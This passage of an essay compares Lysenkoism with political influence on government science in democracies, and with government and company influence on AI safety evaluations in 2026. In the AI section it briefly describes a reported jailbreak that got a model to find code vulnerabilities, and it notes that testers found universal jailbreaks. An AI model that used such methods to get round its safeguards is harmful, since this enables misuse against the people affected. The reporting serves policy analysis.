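
The best test outside the laboratory comes from central banks. In quantitative easing, a central bank buys large amounts of bonds to stimulate the economy. The policy's effect is hard to verify because nobody can observe the same economy without it. *Fifty Shades of QE* (Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues, 2020) examined 54 papers on the policy in the United States, Britain and the euro area, comparing those by central bank researchers with those by academics.

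The central bank papers reported larger effects on output and inflation and used more positive language in their abstracts. Central bank researchers who found larger effects on output also had better careers afterwards. A survey of the banks found that management was substantially involved in producing research.

Yes-men models predict this pattern when a sponsor evaluates its own policy, but the pattern doesn't prove that anyone biased a result. Central bank staff may know the policy better than academics do, and academics may gain from finding that an official policy failed. The link with careers is harder to explain without bias, although better economists might both win promotion and choose methods that happen to find larger effects.

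### Loyal advisers and competent ones

The models so far assume a fixed adviser, but a ruler can choose advisers and may not choose the best. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin explained why in "Dictators and Their Viziers" (a vizier was a chief minister in Muslim courts). The political scientist Scott Gehlbach calls theirs the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies.

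In their model, a competent adviser is dangerous because he can tell which plots against the ruler will succeed. Suppose, for example, that half of all plots would succeed. An adviser who joins a successful plot gains 10, one who joins a failed plot loses 10, and one who stays loyal earns 3. An adviser who cannot tell the plots apart would gain nothing on average by joining one, so he stays loyal. A competent adviser joins only the plots that will succeed and gains 10 each time. The ruler could promise a larger future reward for loyalty, but the adviser would collect it only if the ruler survived, so insecure rulers find it hardest to keep competent advisers.

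In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), one of the two economists calls this a "toy model" and says such models give a rough idea of how things work but are often useless for precise forecasts.

Egorov and Sonin add repression in a later model meant to explain disasters like the Great Leap Forward. Repression makes a ruler less likely to fall but gives the ruler more to lose from falling, presumably because a ruler who has killed many opponents can't expect to retire in peace. The ruler therefore cares more about loyalty and less about competence, and better-informed subordinates have no chance of stopping a bad decision. Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, finds a similar trade-off without needing a coup. In his model, subordinates choose how loyal to be, and those with poor prospects elsewhere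 have more reason to keep the dictator in power.

Zakharov's version fits Lysenko better. Lysenko was an agronomist who could not overthrow Stalin, so his skill at judging plots was irrelevant, but he owed his position to the party, while Vavilov had an international reputation. But the archives suggest that Stalin backed Lysenko because he agreed with him about heredity, not because he wanted a mediocre biologist. Stalin also accepted very able people on the atomic bomb project. The model applies more directly to political appointments and dismissals, such as Mao's removal of Henan's cautious leader.

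### Selected evidence and selected researchers

A sponsor can also get a false picture when no adviser lies. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models how American tobacco companies persuaded policy makers to doubt that smoking causes cancer. The companies publicized independent research that happened to favour them, and published only the convenient results from studies they funded.

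In the model, a group of scientists compares two actions. Action A succeeds half the time and action B slightly more often, but the scientists don't know that B is better. They test B, share their results with some colleagues, and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence. Policy makers start out sceptical about B, run no tests, and hear from some of the scientists. A propagandist sees every result and passes only those that favour A to the policy makers.

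All these results are genuine, and yet the policy makers can become almost certain that A is better while the scientists correctly agree on B. This happens because honest small studies often point the wrong way. If B succeeds 55 per cent of the time, chance alone produces the following:

| Trials per study | Share of honest studies in which B fails more often than it succeeds |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
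| 100 | 13% |
| 1,000 | Less than 0.1% |

In one of the settings Weatherall and colleagues used, 20 scientists run ten trials each per round, so the propagandist has about five misleading studies to share per round. These studies are unusually persuasive because they average three more failures than successes, while the average study has one more success than failures. By the formulas in the paper's appendix, a policy maker would have to hear directly from about 16 of the 20 scientists to balance the propagandist's influence.

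Larger studies make policy makers harder to mislead, but hiring more scientists doesn't necessarily do so. If each policy maker still listens to only a few scientists, the extra ones mainly supply the propagandist with more misleading results. A propagandist who pays for research does best to split it into the smallest possible studies. With 1,000 trials, the propagandist could run 1,000 studies of one trial each and publish only the 450 or so in which B, the option being tested, failed, so that B would seem never to work. Selecting from other people's work is often more effective, and it costs less and is harder to detect.

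Weatherall and colleagues also replaced the propagandist with a journalist who reports one result for each side in every round. Compared with reporting two results at random, this balance never improved the policy makers' beliefs, and the policy makers often learned the truth much more slowly.

The questionnaires on vernalization worked in much the same way, since farms with good results had more reason to reply. But the policy makers in the model are naive and never suspect that someone has selected the evidence. A minister who knew about the selection could discount the reports or ask to see all the trials. The scientists in the model are also free to find the truth and talk about it. The model therefore fits the years after 1948 less well than the mid-1930s, when specialists could still publish their doubts about vernalization while the press praised it.

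Sponsors can also select the researchers. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) begins with drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Doctors believed these drugs would prevent heart attacks. The cardiologist Bernard Lown and his colleagues at Harvard tested this by counting deaths, which took years. Others, including Joel Morganroth, measured whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks. Drug companies funded the second group. When one of its members, Robert Winkle, found signs of deadly side effects, the companies cancelled his contracts. The well-funded researchers published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels, and by the mid-1980s their method was standard. In 1989 a large trial that counted deaths showed that the drugs killed patients. They had probably caused tens of thousands of deaths, and perhaps hundreds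 of thousands.

Morganroth held the same views before and after companies funded him, so Holman and Bruner conclude that the money biased the field without corrupting him. In their model, each researcher has a method that makes the drug look somewhat better or worse than it is. Newcomers copy the methods of established researchers, most often the most productive ones. The company gives extra resources to anyone whose method makes the drug look better than it is. If 5 of 20 researchers use such a method and everyone runs 75 trials a round, a newcomer has a 25 per cent chance of learning it. If the company pays for 100 more trials by each of the five, the chance rises to 44 per cent.

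In the simulations, more company money made researchers less likely to settle on the right answer, unless they had all used equally accurate methods from the start. A public agency that funded the most productive researchers made things worse, because the company had already made its favourites productive. The agency improved the result when it ignored company-funded work in judging applicants.

Soviet officials also favoured methods that gave quick answers, and they controlled all the posts as well as the money. Drug companies, by contrast, could not stop the trial that counted deaths, and several researchers they had funded helped to lead it.

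### Belief, terror and refusal

In most of these models, advisers know the truth or could work it out, and they choose what to report. But when Vavilov supported Lysenko in the early 1930s, he sincerely thought vernalization was promising. Better incentives would therefore not have changed what he reported, though better trials might have.

*Groupthink* (Bénabou 2013) comes closer to modelling sincere error. People in the model take pleasure or pain from thinking about their future, so they have a reason to misread or forget bad news. Their denial can spread when one person's wishful thinking makes a shared project more likely to fail, because colleagues then have a more painful truth to face and more reason to avoid it. This may describe some of the officials at Lushan in 1959, who had staked their careers on the Leap. The model doesn't explain why people believed one particular theory,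 such as the inheritance of acquired characteristics.

The models also treat terror as a severe penalty for dissent and assume that silence is safe. Silence was not safe in the Soviet Union, where the purge of 1936–38 also killed many people who had nothing to do with genetics. When silence is dangerous too, people may protect themselves by denouncing a colleague first, and none of these models includes that response. Terror also removed many people who could have given good advice, and changing the incentives later could not restore their expertise.

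Finally, some people tell the truth when it isn't in their interest. The models explain reasonably well why the three defenders of genetics recanted on the last day of the August session, but not why Joseph Rapoport refused.

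## Surveys and case records of government scientists in democracies

In most of the economists' models, advisers risk losing a bonus or a promotion, not going to prison. The models therefore predict that some government scientists in democracies will also withhold or soften unwelcome findings. Surveys and released documents confirm that this happens, but they are much less clear about how often.

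### American scientists under two presidents

The Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns for policy based on science, has surveyed US federal scientists every few years since the mid-2000s. *Perceived losses of scientific integrity under the Trump administration* (Goldman, Carter and colleagues, 2020) describes the 2018 survey, which the Union ran with Iowa State University. The survey went by email to 63,248 people at 16 agencies and received 4,211 replies, a response rate of 6.67%.

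Respondents said whether they agreed with a series of statements. One was that attention to political interests made it harder for their agency to base decisions on science. Another was that they had avoided working on climate change, or using the phrase "climate change", without being told to.

| Agency | Political interests hinder decisions | Agency follows its scientific integrity policy | Avoided climate change |
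|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | 83% | 46% | 31% |
| Interior Department agencies | 58% | 76% | 26% |
| Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) | 48% | 87% | 5% |
| National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) | 42% | 79% | 16% |
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | 32% | 80% | Not asked |

All five agencies served the same president, so the differences among them probably depend on what they work on and who leads them. Several FDA scientists praised their commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, for taking an interest in the science. At the EPA, the share of scientists who said they could not raise concerns without fear of retaliation rose from 24% in 2015 to 44% in 2018. At the FDA, it fell from 36% in 2006, under George W. Bush, to 22% in 2018.

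The Union of Concerned Scientists repeated the survey in 2022, under Joe Biden, and sent it to more than 46,000 scientists at six agencies. The counts in its report, *Getting Science Back on Track* (2023), imply that about 1,650 people answered a typical question, or less than 4% of those invited. At the EPA, the share of respondents who thought political interests hindered decisions fell from 83% to 48%, but the share who had been asked or told to leave politically contentious words out of their work fell only from 37% to 31%. This second share rose from 30% to 36% at the CDC and from 14% to 25% at the FDA.

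Respondents' opinions of their agencies therefore improved much more than their reports of direct censorship. Some may have judged an agency more kindly under a president they preferred. Much of the censorship may also have come from permanent managers, who stayed when the president changed.

### Canada before and after an election

Canadian evidence supports the second explanation. In June 2013, under Stephen Harper's Conservative government, the Professional Institute of the Public Service of Canada (PIPSC), the union for most federal scientists, invited 15,398 members to take an online survey. The response rate was 26% (4,069 members), far higher than in the American surveys. PIPSC published the results in *The Big Chill* (2013). Scientists' freedom to speak became an issue in the 2015 election, and after the Liberals won, the new government told scientists they could talk to the press.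 PIPSC asked most of the same questions in 2017 for *Defrosting Public Science*, and 18.5% of the 16,377 members it invited replied.

| Answer | 2013 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot speak freely to the media about their work | 90% | 53% |
| Could not publicly report a danger without fear of censure or retaliation | 86% | 73% |
| Managers or press officers had stopped them answering a question | 37% | 20% |
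| Knew of cases where political interference compromised health, safety or the environment | 50% | 23% |
| Knew of cases where their department withheld information and so misled people | 48% | 29% |

The last three rows exaggerate the improvement, because in 2017 the union asked only about events since the election. In 2013 it asked about the previous five years in one of these questions and set no time limit in the other two. The most quoted figure, 90%, is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the question was whether scientists could speak "freely and without constraints", and many employees of any large organization would say no.

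A more informative question was how often anyone had asked Canadian government scientists, for non-scientific reasons, to exclude or alter technical information or conclusions in a government document. In 2013, 24% of respondents answered "often" or "sometimes", counting requests from businesses and campaigners. The figure was 19% for requests from managers and political staff alone. The government did not address the complaint. It replied that Canada led the G7 in supporting research at universities and similar institutes, as quoted in Global News' *Government scientists feel muzzled according to union survey*.

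Fear of retaliation fell much less than the other measures after the election. One scientist wrote in 2017 that middle managers were carrying on as if there had never been an election. Saikkonen and Väliverronen (2022) interviewed ten environmental researchers in government science for *The trickle-down of political and economic control*. They describe a similar process, in which outside pressure reaches scientists through their institutes' management.

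### What self-selected replies can show

PIPSC gave its 2013 results a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points. That margin covers only random sampling error, but these scientists chose whether to reply. About 980 respondents, or 24%, said they had been asked to alter documents. The true share among all the scientists invited could be anywhere from about 6%, if no one who ignored the survey had received such a request, to 80%, if all of them had.

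People with a grievance may be more likely to answer a survey, just as farms with a good harvest were probably more likely to return Lysenko's questionnaires. If censored scientists are three times as likely to reply as others, and 37% of respondents report censorship, the true share is 0.37/(0.37 + 3 × 0.63), or about 16%. Fear can instead make censored scientists less likely to reply. Goldman and colleagues know of officials at the EPA, NOAA and the Fish and Wildlife Service who told staff not to take the 2018 survey.

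Such surveys are better for establishing that something happens and for comparing groups that had similar reasons to reply. Driscoll, Garrard and colleagues (2020) used one this way in *Consequences of information suppression in ecological and conservation sciences*. They advertised an online questionnaire through the Ecological Society of Australia and received 220 complete responses, including 88 from universities, 79 from government and 47 from industry. They say the results cannot be used to estimate the proportion of ecologists affected.

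| Experience | Government | Industry | University |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer unduly modified their work | 34% | 30% | 5% |
| Prohibited from communicating publicly about their research | 52% | 38% | 9% |

The figures for government and industry are close, which suggests that the problem arises when an employer has a stake in the answer, whether or not the employer is the state. Respondents also reported undue changes to internal communications and media statements more than twice as often as changes to journal articles. If that is typical, ministers and the public may get a more distorted account than other scientists do. One government respondent wrote that advisers were "massaging" the information that reached ministers.

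### The Atomic Energy Commission and WASH-740

Unlike surveys, documents can show what officials knew and what they left out. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) is a useful case because from 1954 it had to both promote nuclear power and license reactors. It also paid for most of the country's reactor research and controlled access to the results.

In 1957 Congress was preparing a law to limit the nuclear industry's liability for accidents, and its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked how bad an accident could be. Scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory, which the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) funded, answered in a study called WASH-740. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, they estimated that a reactor that lost its cooling water, emergency cooling and containment could cause 3,400 deaths and $7 billion of property damage. The AEC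 published these figures, adding that experts put the chance of such an accident at around one in a million per reactor per year, and admitted that nobody would ever know the exact probability.

In 1964 the Joint Committee asked for an update. The AEC hoped that seven years of safety research would produce less alarming figures, but utilities were now ordering much larger reactors, which contain more radioactive material. The Brookhaven team calculated that the worst accident could kill up to 45,000 people, injure 100,000, cause $17 billion of damage and contaminate an area the size of Pennsylvania.

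The figures were upper limits. The team assumed that half the reactor's core would escape as fine particles, that no containment building would stop them and that the weather would be as bad as possible. AEC officials could reasonably say that the figures would mislead people who did not know how unlikely the accident was.

But the AEC could not show that a major accident was that unlikely. If reactors run for a total of *N* years without a major accident, engineers can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/*N* per year. To confirm a rate of one in a million, they would need 3 million reactor-years, or 30,000 years of running 100 reactors. The United States had only a handful of power reactors in 1965.

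The AEC decided not to publish the update. Its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, wrote to the Joint Committee that June that the damage could be greater than the 1957 estimate in some circumstances, but that a serious accident remained very unlikely. He left out the new figures, so Congress knew the damage could be greater but not by how much. The Joint Committee, an enthusiastic supporter of nuclear power, did not insist on more information.

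The papers came out in 1973, after a lawyer for opponents of nuclear power demanded them under the Freedom of Information Act. In November 1974 the New York Times reported that Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) files showed years of efforts to conceal safety problems. By then Congress had voted to abolish the AEC and give licensing to a separate body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

The AEC had meanwhile sponsored a new study, the Reactor Safety Study, which estimated the probability of accidents and was much more reassuring. Outside reviewers later found that the study had understated the uncertainty in its estimates. The new commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979, two months before a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted.

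The AEC could keep the Brookhaven figures private for eight years because it owned the study and nobody outside had the data to repeat the work. It did not need to arrest anyone or make the scientists change their calculation.

### US science policy in 2025–26

Trump returned to office in January 2025 and on 23 May signed the executive order "Restoring Gold Standard Science". The order cites the many published results that other researchers have failed to reproduce, a loss of public trust, and past misuse of evidence by federal agencies, including in the CDC's guidance on reopening schools during the COVID-19 pandemic. It requires federal science to be reproducible, open about uncertainty and falsifiable, which are good standards that Lysenko's questionnaires would all have failed to meet.

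The dispute is mainly about who applies the order's standards. The order puts a senior official chosen by the agency's head in charge of alleged violations, and it cancels the Biden administration's changes to scientific integrity policies. An official could demand more certainty for a finding they dislike than for one they welcome. Whether this happens will depend on individual decisions.

In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines. Kennedy said that conflicts of interest had made the committee a rubber stamp, although members already had to declare their interests and abstain from votes that affected those interests. The new members included several prominent vaccine critics. In December the committee voted to stop recommending hepatitis B vaccine for all newborns, and in January 2026 the CDC shortened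 its list of vaccines recommended for all children. The administration said the shorter list would restore trust and be closer to those of countries such as Denmark.

Kennedy also cancelled nearly $500 million of contracts for mRNA vaccines, saying the vaccines did not protect well against respiratory infections. According to *Can we compare Donald Trump's health chief to Soviet science boss* (Crease, 2025), he had the CDC rewrite its website's statement on the cause of autism to match his own opinion. Of these actions, this is the closest to an official doctrine, since an agency changed its stated conclusion because its political head disagreed with it.

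### Comparisons with Lysenko

Critics have compared the science policies of American presidents with Lysenkoism. *Protecting Science from Abuse Requires a Broader Form of Outreach* (Chan, Higgins and Porder, 2005) mentions Lysenko while accusing the Bush administration of bending evidence to its goals. *Anti-science kills* (Hotez, 2021) compares Trump's first-term response to COVID-19 with Lysenkoism, but accepts that the American events were on "a far lesser scale".

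Crease and Grimes (2025) compare Kennedy to Lysenko in *"Make America Healthy Again" will make the world sicker*. Grimes's best example is from April 2025, when Kennedy announced that the government would know the cause of autism by September. Like Lysenko's promise of a new wheat in two to three years, this offered an answer faster than specialists thought possible. That September the administration blamed acetaminophen (paracetamol) taken in pregnancy, but larger studies do not show this link.

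*Politicizing science funding undermines public trust in science* (Efimov, Flier and colleagues, 2024) compares diversity requirements in US research funding with Soviet rules that favoured scientists from worker and peasant families. Under Biden, the Department of Energy required every research proposal to include a plan for promoting diversity and inclusion. At NASA, panels made up half of scientists and half of diversity professionals assessed such plans.

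Efimov and colleagues' strongest point is that NASA's guidelines rewarded applicants for showing awareness of "systemic barriers" in their own teams, even if an applicant believed there were none. NASA was therefore asking scientists to affirm a disputed factual claim in return for money. But the requirements concerned how teams recruited and worked, and Efimov and colleagues give no example of an agency that suppressed or altered a research result because of them.

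Kennedy's case is closer to Lysenkoism, because he has intervened in conclusions about health. The two still differ in how severely scientists are punished and in whether one view has a monopoly. American scientists can lose grants and jobs, but they can say publicly that Kennedy is wrong, and universities still teach the science he disputes.

Writers on both sides also misstate the Soviet history. Efimov and colleagues blame Lysenko's methods for devastating famines in the Soviet Union and China, and Grimes makes a similar claim, but the evidence is poor. Grimes also writes that nuclear scientists removed Lysenko in a coup in 1964, when in fact party leaders removed Khrushchev. Crease writes that Lysenko lost his influence before Stalin died, which is about a decade too early.

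South Africa is better evidence that a democracy can cause deaths this way. From 1999 President Thabo Mbeki's elected government doubted that HIV causes AIDS and withheld antiretroviral drugs from patients at the public clinics it controlled. Mbeki never controlled what South African scientists concluded, and more than 5,000 scientists and doctors signed a declaration that HIV was the cause. Grimes cites estimates that the policy caused more than 330,000 deaths.

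### Courts, elections and outside science

In 2002, South Africa's Constitutional Court ordered the government to provide a drug that prevents mothers from passing HIV to their babies. The drug's benefits were well documented abroad, so the judges did not have to trust the health ministry's account of the science.

American courts have mostly ruled on procedure. In 2025 the energy secretary picked five researchers who doubted mainstream estimates of climate risk to write a report, and the EPA cited it in proposing to revoke its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger health. More than 85 scientists published a rebuttal. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that the Energy Department had broken the law on advisory committees. Outside criticism had made the report less useful, but the EPA revoked the finding in February, mainly on legal grounds that did not depend on the report.

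In March 2026 another federal judge suspended the CDC's shorter vaccine list and most of the new appointments to the vaccine committee. Courts have protected research money less well. In August 2025 the Supreme Court let the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, keep cancelling grants it linked to diversity and gender, on the grounds that claims for the money belonged in a different court.

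Foreign science has been harder for the administration to control. In 2025 Danish researchers published a study of about 1.2 million children that found no link between aluminium in vaccines and autism or other chronic conditions. Kennedy demanded that the journal retract it, and the editors refused. Several American states and medical societies now issue their own vaccine advice. But other funders can replace only part of the lost money, since the NIH has a budget of about $50 billion a year, far more than any private foundation spends.

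Elections can correct political interference, as Canada's partly did, but they also bring in the politicians who interfere. New governments restore rules faster than they rebuild staff. The Union of Concerned Scientists calculates that the EPA lost an average of about 219 scientists a year between 2016 and 2020. In 2022 a Fish and Wildlife Service scientist wrote of a "constant fear" that another administration would undo the repairs. Eos' *The State of the Science 1 Year On* (2026) reports that the whole federal workforce was 9.9% smaller in January 2026 than in September 2024. By then the EPA had also closed its research office.

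## Government influence on AI safety findings so far

AI safety research differs from climate or vaccine science because private companies build the most capable models and do much of the testing. A government can influence this work by deciding whether a company may release a model, what anyone may publish about it, or what a safety finding says. It can use one of these powers without the others, as in 1965, when the Atomic Energy Commission kept Brookhaven's accident figures out of print but did not make the scientists change them. In 2026 the US government openly restricted the release of AI models but kept most of its reasons and rules secret. It is much harder to tell whether officials have changed any finding.

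### The executive order of 2 June

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order called "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". According to the law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the order directed agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, and to set the level at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". It also called for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the government would help choose. The order states that it does not authorize compulsory licensing.

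Lawyers disagreed about how voluntary this would be. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days, and warned that the framework could lead to stronger federal oversight. A writer for the legal journal Just Security argued that courts would quickly block compulsory licensing unless existing law or a new act of Congress authorized it. Ten days after the order, the government used a different law to stop a release.

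### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, received an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic said it could comply only by switching the models off for everyone.

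The government did not publish the directive, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes, so most of what is known about it comes from the company it restricted. An official did confirm that the Commerce Department issued it, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The method amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic had watched a demonstration that found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Before the launch, the US government, the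 UK AI Security Institute and private testers had helped Anthropic attack the safeguards for thousands of hours. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that works for a wide range of forbidden requests.

If this account is right, both sides agreed that someone had bypassed a safeguard but disagreed about how much that mattered. Anthropic argued that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. It had a commercial interest in calling the problem small, and outsiders can't judge whether the problem was small without the government's evidence.

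The motive is also unclear. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it rested on no formal test or agreed threshold, and left open whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to hurt a company they disliked. Either way, they were treating a model as more dangerous than its developer did. Lysenko's sponsors made the opposite mistake by accepting good news too easily. The AI episode is therefore poor evidence that governments will push for reassuring conclusions, but better evidence that a government can act on a safety judgment without showing how it reached it.

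On 30 June the department lifted the controls, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. The company gave no reason for the change in its short announcement, which the programmer Willison (2026) reproduced.

### GPT-5.6 and the trusted partners

OpenAI had meanwhile negotiated a limited launch, a milder restriction than Anthropic's, which had to withdraw models that people were already using. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the arrangement on 26 June. Under pressure from the administration, it would first offer its new GPT-5.6 models only to a limited group of organizations that the federal government had vetted. This is some evidence that the government was not pursuing only Anthropic.

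The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. That seems a fair description of June, when one company obeyed a legal order and another complied without a published one. These two cases show that the government can delay a release, but not what criteria it uses or whether a company that refused would have faced consequences.

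Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that they would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued, as Allen (2026) describes in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

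The government did have to list what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the list, which covers 60 pages:

| Withheld records | Pages | Date in 2026 | Grounds for secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; internal deliberations and legal advice |
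| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

The first message to a company about trusted partners came the day before OpenAI confirmed its limited launch and five weeks before the date on the framework. Officials were therefore approving a model's first users before they had finished the rules for approval.

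Some of this secrecy is reasonable. The lists of partners came from companies' confidential customer lists, and a published test of hacking ability might help hackers. The case for keeping all seven pages of the framework secret seems weaker, since officials could presumably describe what they ask of companies without revealing the tests. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

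Protect Democracy had asked for the rules, the partners and the legal authority, but not for any test results, so the list can't show whether officials suppressed or altered a finding.

### The government testing bodies

Two state bodies can make such findings. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) belongs to the Commerce Department, which also issued the directive against Anthropic. CAISI tests models before release, but only if companies agree. According to the James Madison Institute, a think tank that opposes compulsory review, Anthropic and OpenAI have offered their models since 2024, and many other leading developers have joined them. The institute argues that any government checkpoint will eventually become a political tool. The UK AI Security Institute is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and also depends on voluntary access.

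Politicians or their officials choose who runs the American and British AI safety institutes. The US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, named the first American director, Elizabeth Kelly, in February 2024, and the Senate does not vote on the post. In Britain, Rishi Sunak's government picked the investor Ian Hogarth in 2023 to chair the task force that became the institute. Neither government passed a law to establish its institute. Such a law could have given the director a fixed term and some protection from dismissal.

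Governments have also openly changed what the two bodies work on. In 2025, new governments removed "Safety" from both bodies' names. The British government said its institute would concentrate on security risks and not deal with bias or free speech. In March 2025, according to Wired, the American body's parent agency sent outside partners new instructions that dropped "AI safety" from the skills it wanted and asked for work on reducing "ideological bias". A sponsor can affect what researchers find by choosing which questions they study, even if it doesn't alter their results.

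Both bodies publish some of their results. In late 2024 they released joint evaluations of an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model. In December 2025 the British institute published a report on trends across more than 30 models, which said it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. The finding was unwelcome to the companies but did British ministers little political harm, since they had not built the models.

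CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek is a better test of political influence because the sponsor clearly had a preference. The administration had asked for evaluations of Chinese models. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models were less capable than leading American ones and easier to misuse, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that American AI "dominates". The finding may well be right. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models and repeat many of the tests, so a false result would be risky to publish. A misleading result about an unreleased American model would be much safer for the people who produced it, because outsiders couldn't repeat the tests.

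In its June statement, Anthropic does not accuse any official of altering a test result. But even a complete absence of accusations would be weak evidence that the bodies are free from pressure, because there have been few evaluations and much about them is secret. Suppose officials press for a softer result in one evaluation in ten, and the public hears of one such case in five. Each evaluation then has a 2% chance of producing a publicly known case, so the chance that 30 evaluations produce none is 0.98^30, or about 55%.

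Having both an American and a British testing body helps somewhat, because American officials who changed a result would have to worry that British testers had examined the same model. This protection works only if the company gives both bodies access and the British institute is willing to publish a result that embarrasses an ally.

### Anthropic's risk report and METR's review

Private companies can also prefer one answer to a research question, and Anthropic's reports on its own research provide a comparison. Its risk reports discuss, among other things, whether AI is speeding up AI development. If it is, dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has prepared for them. In May 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a review of this part of Anthropic's February report and an updated review that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public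 version.

In its next report, published in August, Anthropic said that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code in its products, and that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this report with a private version that METR also read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

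The public statement that research had not yet doubled in speed was accurate about the central estimate but left out how close it was to doubling. If the estimate is 1.97 with a standard error of 0.2 (an invented figure), there is a 44% chance that the true value is above 2. Few readers would guess this from the public statement.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with the report that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that Anthropic now appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

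The same day, METR published a longer study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had given METR's staff internal metrics, benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with researchers. Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The main benchmark analysis gave a factor of 1.9, which ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about task difficulty. Outside readers cannot see most of the evidence that could have narrowed this range, because Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR had found most informative.

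Anthropic's power to edit METR's work varied from one publication to the next:

| METR's publication in 2026 | What Anthropic could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the August report's section on misalignment, 20 October | Veto the review or redact any part | No redactions; minor changes after comments from Anthropic |
| Assessment of research acceleration, 5 November | Redact non-public information | Most of the key evidence removed, but METR's main conclusions published |
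| Summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.2, 9 November | Review and edit the text | METR approved the final version |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say they did not change any of the conclusions in their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* during Anthropic's review. Their work relied only on the risk report, so it contained fewer secrets to remove. The terms for the Mythos summary, which METR (2026) printed above the text, gave Anthropic a say in the wording, and readers can't see what, if anything, the company changed. In the acceleration study, by contrast, METR could say where evidence was missing and whether its conclusions depended on that evidence.

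Anthropic justified the redactions by saying the details could help other AI developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, also called the details commercially sensitive and accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check. The safety argument has some force, because publishing a method for speeding up AI research could make the problem worse. But it also means the company has the most reason to withhold evidence when AI research is speeding up most, which is when outsiders most need to see it.

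A committee of the British Parliament asked for the full text. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and was still weighing the trade-off between secrecy and verification. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day in a letter with the same title. Byrne (2026) accepted that Anthropic might have good reason not to publish the material, but said the company could still show it to the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

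## Whether political sponsors would dictate an AGI project's safety conclusions

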